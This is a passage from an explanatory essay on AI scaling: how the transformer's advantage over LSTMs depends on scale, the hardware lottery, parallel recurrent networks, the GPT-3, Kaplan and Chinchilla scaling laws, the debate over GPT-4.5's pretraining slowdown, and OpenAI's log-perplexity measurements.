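| 1.0 | 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,100-fold |

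The published exponents are rounded, so the results for 3.4 and 2.5 are slightly below the 7.9-fold and 29-fold that Gundlach and colleagues report. They extrapolate a roughly 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels.

An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute efficiency gain grows with training compute in this way. A researcher working at the scale of the table's first row would hardly have noticed the transformer's advantage, while one with a million times more compute would have needed it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute can therefore stop people from discovering a good idea as well as from using it.

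Most of the other changes did not become more valuable with more compute. Years of refinement had barely changed the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for the modern one.

Extrapolated to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the gains since the LSTM multiply to about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed 352-fold, a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data contributed 3.7-fold, and everything else contributed about 2.6-fold. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add. The first two improvements, which depend on scale, account for 2.55 and 0.57 of the total base-10 logarithm of 3.53, or 88% together.

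Both sides of the old argument can cite this result. Gundlach and colleagues use a historical trend in which the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold gain equals a little over four years of growth. McCarthy would recognise the gain as the kind of breakthrough he thought the field was missing.

But most of the gain appeared only because developers kept buying more compute. If the same modern transformer design is scaled up along the historical trend, its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year without any new invention, while its efficiency relative to other transformers doesn't rise at all. Some of what researchers had counted as a steady flow of new algorithms may therefore have been the growing value of a single old algorithm. That supports the pacing claim, since it leaves less progress for new ideas to explain.

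### How reliable the estimate is

All of this evidence comes from very small models, and extrapolating from the largest experiments to 2023 spans about five orders of magnitude. The research institute Epoch AI objected in a newsletter post that the scale-dependence might itself change at larger scales.

The LSTM curve is the weaker of the two. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves only to results from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP upwards. Their largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, that run took about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. If so, the LSTM's slope is fitted to roughly one order of magnitude of compute, and even the 29-fold figure requires extrapolating somewhat beyond the data.

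Small mistakes in estimating the slope therefore change the total gain a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the error at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of it. Their estimate also changed between versions of the paper, and the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930-fold for the same period. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows is much more reliable than any of these totals.

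The LSTM also had only one layer, because a two-layer version did worse at every size tested. But its training traced errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use 128. The paper also acknowledges that people spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

The experiments leave out better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained seven generations of public model designs on seven generations of public datasets, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs, but it supports the finding that refinements after the switch helped little at small scale. Patel and Han think work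 on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, since large training runs are prone to breaking down.

### The hardware lottery

The transformer may also owe its success to the hardware available at the time. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

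Hooker's main example is the long gap between the neural networks of the 1980s and successes such as AlexNet. Ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying the large tables of numbers that neural networks rely on, so the networks succeeded only after people repurposed graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and films. In 2012, one project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

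Moravec measured computing power as a single quantity, whereas Hooker argues that its form determines which ideas can use it. An approach that doesn't suit the available hardware gains little from faster chips, and its failure can look like evidence against the idea. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a vision design meant to correct weaknesses of convolution. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips built for neural networks. As chips become more specialised, pursuing ideas that don't suit them becomes more expensive.

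*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers. Chip designers now optimise for them, which may lead researchers to neglect model designs that would be better in the long run.

The 2017 paper supports this. Vaswani and colleagues chose their method of comparing queries and keys over an alternative of similar theoretical complexity, noting that theirs was much faster in practice because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. They designed the transformer to fit its hardware, so "lottery" is a slightly misleading word for its success.

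But hardware fit does not directly explain Gundlach and colleagues' results. They measured compute in FLOP, so idle processor time did not count against the LSTM, yet the LSTM still fell further behind as compute grew. Hooker's argument could apply only indirectly, if LSTMs were so slow to train that fewer people worked on improving them, leaving the LSTM in the comparison worse than it might have been.

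Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but researchers have recently come close to finding out for recurrent networks.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez et al., 2025) showed how to train LSTMs in parallel. The method treats the memories at all tokens as unknowns in one large system of equations. It guesses all of them at once, replaces the LSTM's curved functions with straight-line approximations around that guess, solves the simpler equations, and uses the solution as its next guess.

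The simpler equations have the form *h*<sub>new</sub> = *ah* + *b*, where *h* is the memory. Two such steps in a row give

*a*<sub>2</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + *b*<sub>2</sub> = (*a*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub>)*h* + (*a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)

which is a single step of the same form. Processors can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and get through 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. Three repetitions of the whole procedure were enough for the networks they tested, and it ran up to 665 times faster than going token by token.

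They then trained models of about 7 billion parameters. The LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, slightly better than the transformer's 9.55. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity.) By the usual rules of thumb, such a run takes about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, roughly half the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. At that compute, the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues would put the LSTM's perplexity about 75% above the transformer's. The two studies used different data, but that is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement.

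Danieli and colleagues also used a different LSTM. They simplified its memory so that the numbers in it no longer influenced each other directly, and they put it in place of attention in an otherwise modern transformer, with some parts from a newer recurrent design called Mamba. This suggests that much of the LSTM's disadvantage in the smaller study came from the older architecture around it rather than from recurrence. Results on tests of the models' abilities were more mixed, and the transformer clearly beat the LSTM on one test of working out what pronouns refer to.

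*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of compute. It compares transformers with xLSTM, a revised LSTM whose main version can also train in parallel, in 672 training runs using between 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 8.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At equal compute, xLSTM had the lower error throughout. Beck and colleagues attribute this to attention, which needs computation that grows with the square of the passage's length. Recurrence needs less, so the same compute can train a larger model. Beck and colleagues made xLSTM, and some of them work for a company that develops it. They compared only prediction errors, not performance on other tasks.

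Average error can hide what attention is good at. A recurrent network must compress everything it has processed into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at any earlier token. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) notes that linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and works like a recurrent network, does about as well as full attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving details from a text. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also considers a single average error too crude for comparing these designs.

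Many developers have therefore combined the two. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which have up to 397 billion parameters, use three recurrent-style layers for every layer of full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). In March 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind. Ai2 (2026) reports that the model matched Olmo 3, the institute's earlier transformer, on a general-knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens.

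Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that the hybrid performed best in that model's scaling experiments, followed by a purely recurrent network, the standard transformer, and networks built on the recurrent design Mamba2. The gaps stayed about the same as compute grew, so the hybrid's roughly twofold advantage does not seem to depend on scale in the way Gundlach and colleagues describe for the transformer.

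Theorists disagree about how much the recurrent layers add. The model's technical paper, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), argues that hybrids can express tasks that neither attention nor recurrent layers can express alone. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) concludes that adding even a very large number of linear layers to a few layers of full attention helps only marginally.

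These rivals weaken the claim that the transformer was indispensable. Recurrent networks could apparently have performed about as well at large scale if people had known how to train them in parallel and what to build around them. That knowledge took years to develop, and much of it came from work on transformers. The transformer was available in 2017, just before the compute to exploit it grew enormously. It deserves credit for bringing progress forward by several years, but not for achieving something no other design could have.

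Hybrids are also a small problem for the method claim. An LSTM has word order built in, while a transformer has to learn what positions mean, so the transformer's growing advantage looked like clear evidence for building in less structure. Developers have now put some of that structure back, and it still helps in models far larger than those of 2017.

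## GPT-3 and the scaling laws for language models

In 2020 the AI company OpenAI came close to testing the effect of scale alone. It built GPT-3 using the design of GPT-2, its 2019 transformer language model, but with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that the main design change was in some of GPT-3's layers, which limit the earlier tokens each token can draw on.

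GPT-3 went only through pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It processed 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times AlexNet's training compute. Microsoft provided the graphics processors. Moravec had used Microsoft as an example of a company that might give researchers far more computing power.

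Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI also used more text and chose it more carefully. It filtered web pages by their similarity to well-written sources, and training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web pages. But OpenAI also trained seven smaller models, each on 300 billion tokens of the same mixture. Across GPT-3 and these seven models, the text stays the same while training compute varies by a factor of 1,400.

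### Learning a task from the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. With GPT-3, they could instead write a few examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues, without changing any of the model's parameters. If the prompt lists "bread: pain" and "cheese: fromage" and ends with "milk:", the likely continuation is "lait".

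Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. They suggest that models develop the ability during pretraining, where a single passage sometimes repeats the same small task. They leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models, with between 20 and 100 examples in the prompt.

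| | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tests | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
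| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| ANLI, judging whether a statement follows from a text | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best fine-tuned system still had a clear lead on SuperGLUE, with 89.0%. But on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 got 71.2% right from memory, while the best earlier system got 68.0% with fine-tuning and access to documents. On a harder set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 29.9% right, up from GPT-2's 4% but below a fine-tuned model's 36.6%.

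Larger models also made better use of the examples. In the LAMBADA test, a model predicts the last word of a passage. Adding examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10, to 86.4%. Other researchers had recently cited slow gains on this test as a sign that more hardware and data were not the way forward.

Some of the test questions were probably in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues found that the overlap had little effect on most test results.

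GPT-3 strengthens the case for the narrow version of the method claim, but not the wide one. A single model did reasonably well at dozens of tasks that had each previously needed a separately trained system.

### The first scaling law

OpenAI had reason to expect that a bigger model would predict text better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that log-perplexity *L* fell with training compute *C* according to

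*L* = (*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is a fitted constant of about 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The formula assumes plenty of text and the best model size for each budget. Ten times the compute lowers log-perplexity by 11%. GPT-3 and its smaller siblings extended the trend by two orders of magnitude with only a slight departure from it.

For a fixed number of parameters, the shape of the network hardly affected performance. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is strong evidence for the hardware-first view, because performance depended mainly on compute and very little on these details of the design.

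Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more text, but their advice was poor. They found that the best model size grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the amount of text only as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>. By their estimate, a developer with a thousand times the compute should make the model about 155 times larger and use only 6.5 times as much text. Developers took this advice seriously, and over the next two years they built models with up to 530 billion parameters, most of which were trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had been.

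### How Chinchilla beat a model four times its size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis at DeepMind with more than 400 models. They fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, like the 1.9 in Gundlach and colleagues' formula. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to the limited amount of training. The fitted values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

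Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP. Each token requires two FLOP per parameter to run the model and, as with AlexNet, another four to calculate the adjustments. A fixed compute budget therefore fixes the product of *N* and *D*, so a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of training tokens.

DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of its size would do better with the same amount of compute if it trained on over four times as much text. They built that model and called it Chinchilla. The table applies the formula to three models.

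| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1,400 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute, 6*ND* (FLOP) | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Error from limited size | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited training | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
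| Predicted log-perplexity | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was already so large that extra parameters could gain it very little, and most of its avoidable error came from too little text. Going from Gopher to Chinchilla adds 0.031 to the error through smaller size and takes away 0.088 through more text. (The rule 6*ND* makes Chinchilla's budget look 17% larger than Gopher's, but Hoffmann and colleagues' more detailed count puts them level.)

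Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, and on BIG-bench, a large set of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. DeepMind also changed a few other things, such as the method for adjusting the parameters, so the amount of text may not explain the entire gap. Chinchilla also took much less computation to run.

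Twenty training tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. Many developers now deliberately go far beyond it, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run.

### What the mistake cost

The formula can also be used to estimate how much compute developers wasted by following the old advice. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could have matched GPT-3's predicted log-perplexity with about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and Gopher's with about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The correction therefore improved compute efficiency about 2.6-fold for GPT-3 and 3.4-fold for Gopher, close to the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to it. The training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the waste was equivalent to somewhat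 less than a year of growth. It would have kept rising if developers had followed the same advice with larger budgets.

Researchers have found several reasons why Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow faster than the amount of training text. Developers usually make large adjustments to a model's parameters early in training and smaller ones towards the end, and the small ones noticeably lower the error. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for all their models and treated the error partway through as the result of a shorter run. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that a model at that point has not yet had its small adjustments, so short runs looked worse than they really are. This distorted the comparison between compute budgets. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

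The two laws also differed because the groups counted parameters differently. Weng (2026), a former OpenAI research executive, discusses how to reconcile them in her review *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the review, explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a sizeable share of small models. Pearce and Song (2024) included them in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, and much of the disagreement disappeared. Weng therefore regards the older rule as an approximation that holds for small models rather than as simply wrong.

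That is a fair defence of the measurements, but developers used the rule for models a hundred times larger than any in the experiments. They could have built better models with the same computers. OpenAI had collected nearly a trillion words of web text and could have trained a smaller model on more of it. McCarthy's complaint that people did not know how to use their computers applies here, although his remedy was theoretical insight. DeepMind's remedy took a lot of compute, because it required several hundred training runs, some of them with models ten times as large as Kaplan's largest.

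### Why each further gain costs more

Both scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always reduces the error by the same fraction. As the error shrinks, that fraction of it becomes a smaller amount, so developers have to multiply compute by a larger factor each time to reduce the error by the same amount.

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, if a developer divides the budget in the best way, the avoidable error (the part above *E*) is proportional to 1 / *C*<sup>0.154</sup>, where the exponent is αβ / (α + β). Ten times the compute removes 30% of this error. The table starts from Chinchilla's budget, and log-perplexity falls by 0.06 at each step.

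| Predicted log-perplexity | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | – |
| 1.87 | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.5-fold |
| 1.81 | 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14-fold |
| 1.75 | 4.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 90-fold |

Kaplan's version has no *E*, but its exponent is only 0.050, so halving log-perplexity still takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, or about a million times. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but they wrote that it must flatten out before the error reaches zero. The forecast therefore included diminishing returns from the start, and later reports of a slowdown in pretraining are new information only if models did worse than these curves predict.

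Exponential growth in compute can offset the rising amount needed for each further reduction in error. If training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the avoidable error falls by about a fifth every year. This is the most exact form of the pacing claim, and the evidence supports it well for prediction error. However, the claim relies heavily on somebody continuing to pay for that growth.

The philosopher Toby Ord is less impressed by better algorithms. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he argues that they reduce the compute needed for each level of quality by a constant factor, perhaps three, but don't change how steeply that compute rises from one level to the next. He says computer scientists would not call repeated constant-factor improvements to an exponentially slow method great progress. Experiments from 2017 by Hestness and colleagues, which Weng also reviews, suggest the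 same. Across translation, speech and image tasks, the slope of the error curve depended mainly on the task, and changing the design mostly moved the whole curve up or down. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the transformer with the LSTM is an exception, though the LSTM curve was the weaker part of their evidence.

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, partly answers Ord. Compute in these laws is an abstract count of operations, which leaves out the resources needed to perform them. A steep rise in operations is more affordable if the cost of each one keeps falling, as Moravec was counting on.

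It is also hard to judge how much a reduction of 0.06 matters. It makes the correct next token only 6% more probable on average, but these gains multiply, so the model gives a real passage of 100 tokens about 400 times the probability it did before.

### How reliable the fits are

The numbers in these tables look more precise than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how fast the best model size grows with compute. Fitting the formula gave an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, and another method gave one between 0.462 and 0.534, so the two ranges don't overlap. For Gopher's compute budget, their estimates of the best size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

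Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data and concluded that the original ranges were implausibly narrow. According to DeepTech深科技, the original fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and the resulting small numbers made it stop too early. By then, other work had relied on the constants. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt* lists studies of carbon emissions and running costs, as well as a popular blog post about running out of training text.

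The conclusions can be sensitive to how the constants are rounded. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a log-perplexity of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937, which would suggest that no amount of extra size could have made up for the missing text. But if β is 0.284, which also rounds to 0.28, the infinitely large model has a lower log-perplexity than Chinchilla.

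This problem extends beyond DeepMind. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that choices about the formula, the training and the fitting method can change a paper's conclusions. Most of the papers didn't report enough detail for others to check their results.

The formula also assumes that every token is new. According to work that Weng reviews, repeating text helps less each time, and repetition hurts larger models more. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, several hundred times GPT-3's entire training dataset.

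There is stronger evidence for the advice to use more text than for the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods supported the advice without the formula, and Chinchilla was a single full-size test of it.

### Prediction error and ability

The scaling laws describe log-perplexity, but most people care about which tasks a model can do. Log-perplexity fell smoothly with size among the eight GPT-3 models, while the scores in the first table followed no single pattern. SuperGLUE scores rose fairly steadily. Addition scores stayed near zero up to 1.3 billion parameters and were perfect at 175 billion. On ANLI, which has three possible answers, the seven smallest models did no better than the one-third expected from guessing. None of the models learned to read words backwards. Some of the jump in addition may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum, but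 nobody could have predicted from log-perplexity alone which of these tasks a larger model would learn.

Chinchilla's lower error did not make it better than Gopher on every measure either. It did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. When DeepMind had both models write without a prompt, they produced toxic text about equally often.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that the relation is law-like only for error on new text from a fixed mixture of data. For example, the formula predicts errors only 0.01 apart for GPT-3 and Gopher, yet Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and GPT-3 43.9%. The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is much larger, at 0.06, but Chinchilla scored only 7.6 points higher than Gopher. DeepMind fitted the formula's constants to its own collection of text, and the formula counts every token as equal to one from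 that collection, so it misses whatever Gopher gained from better data.

Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* likewise finds it unclear how a trend in the error translates into what a model does. Forecasting abilities directly was also hard. In 2021, a year after Kaplan and colleagues published their law, 73 experienced forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast in March 2022.

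## GPT-4.5 and the reported slowdown in pretraining

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large language model, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many people concluded that scaling had stopped working, although the scaling laws had predicted diminishing returns. The report counts against those laws only if Orion did worse than they predicted for its compute.

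### The reports about Orion

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports, citing The Information's sources, that Orion was better than GPT-4 at language but not consistently better at programming, and that it might cost more to run. OpenAI researchers partly blamed the small gains on a shortage of good training text, because developers had already used most of what was publicly available. Orion had therefore trained partly on text generated by GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, and one employee worried that it would come to resemble those older models. There were similar stories about Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's largest Claude model. In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) thought the era of explosive AI growth might be ending.

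Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave these reports more weight. He told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that an age of scaling had given way to a new age of discovery. In December, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, he explained that compute keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said pretraining as people knew it would end.

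Sutskever's argument is compatible with the scaling laws. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a developer who runs out of new text can still reduce the error due to a model's limited size, but not the rest of the error. The argument is a bigger problem for the pacing claim, because if Sutskever is right, data is the limit on progress.

OpenAI's staff disputed the idea of a plateau. Marketing AI Institute quotes one who wrote that training larger models for longer "is absolutely still a thing" and that adding computation at answer time had become a second way to scale.

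### What GPT-4.5 cost and what it could do

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two former employees told Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, that the company had meant it to be GPT-5. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI declined to give its size or training compute. Kahn cites outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant about ten times the pretraining compute. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

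With these figures, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a log-perplexity of 2.00 for GPT-3, 1.83 for a well-proportioned model with GPT-4's compute, and 1.79 for one with ten times as much. The predicted improvement falls from 0.17 in the first step to 0.04 in the second. This calculation leaves out changes in data and methods, but it shows that a much smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion was not evidence that the scaling law had failed.

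*OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (Gülen, 2024) reports that Orion reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training, which made the rest of the run look disappointing. This looks less alarming on the same assumptions, because 20% of ten times GPT-4's compute is already twice what GPT-4 used. The remaining training multiplied Orion's compute by only five, which by the formula removes about 22% of the avoidable error.

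OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, a cheaper general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly or tasks completed.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
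| MMMLU, exam questions in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so improvement had not halted. It answered many more factual questions correctly, and it solved four times as many competition problems even though OpenAI had not trained it to reason step by step. Some of the gain may have come from later training stages, where OpenAI also used new techniques. Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025) quotes Karpathy as finding everything "a little bit better" in ways that were hard to point to.

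The price was much harder to defend. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. Customers paid 15 to 30 times as much for seven more percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. The reasoning model o1 cost $15 and $60, and Kahn reports that many early users found o1 better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics, coding and logic. OpenAI also lacked the hardware to offer GPT-4.5 widely at once. Quartz reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs". OpenAI later withdrew its support for the model, and its *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* page recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 instead, both at $2 per million input tokens.

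By early 2025, therefore, a dollar spent on pretraining bought less improvement than before, and OpenAI had found a better use for the money. But AI progress as a whole sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general ability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

In a recorded conversation with the GPT-4.5 team in April 2025, Altman said that computing power no longer limited the best models OpenAI could produce, which is hard to reconcile with the hardware-first view. His colleagues expected data to become the constraint, as Sutskever had. OpenAI was short of machines to serve its customers, but Moravec had described a different shortage.

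### Marcus's forecasts

Gary Marcus had been predicting trouble for longer than anyone else in this dispute. In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that scaling laws, like the trend in computer chips, were observations that might stop holding, and that they measured prediction rather than comprehension. He thought deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and noted that larger models were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods.

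Several of his predictions held. For 2024 he forecast many models at about GPT-4's level, no great leap beyond it, price wars, and no reliable fix for hallucination, in which models make up facts. By late that year, The Decoder reported that different companies' MMLU scores were converging. GPT-4.5 still made up answers to 37% of SimpleQA's questions, down from 62% for GPT-4o. According to Kahn, he called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". He called GPT-5, released in August 2025, overdue and underwhelming.

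Marcus's forecast of a wall was poor. GPT-4 came out a year after the essay and was much better than GPT-3 at reasoning, the kind of ability he had thought scaling was failing to improve. By 2026 language models were solving open problems in mathematics. That also casts doubt on a more precise forecast he made in 2022, when he challenged Elon Musk to a bet. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

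In 2025 Marcus answered that the later gains had not come from scaling alone. He argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run ordinary code, which is a symbolic method. He also welcomed Sutton's criticism of language models as a sign that even the bitter lesson's author had abandoned them. He has a point about the code, but a model learns when to write a program and what to put in it, which is far from the innate structure he had called for in the dispute over AlphaGo.

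His answer also makes the claim of a "wall" hard to test. If the wall applies only to pretraining, successes that depend on reinforcement learning or tools can't refute it. A fair test requires measuring what pretraining achieved before developers added anything else, and the leading companies kept such measurements private until late 2026.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published such measurements for the company's own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and considers most other techniques ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. He proposes log-perplexity as a common yardstick for AI companies that want to agree on safety limits.

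Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in a text before seeing it. A value of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of *e*<sup>−0.91</sup>, or 40%.

The table combines figures from OpenAI's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with a value for GPT-4o and o1 that Anthropic later cited.

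| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| Level at which groundbreaking results in mathematics began | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the series, plotting the 13 models' log-perplexity against their release dates. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

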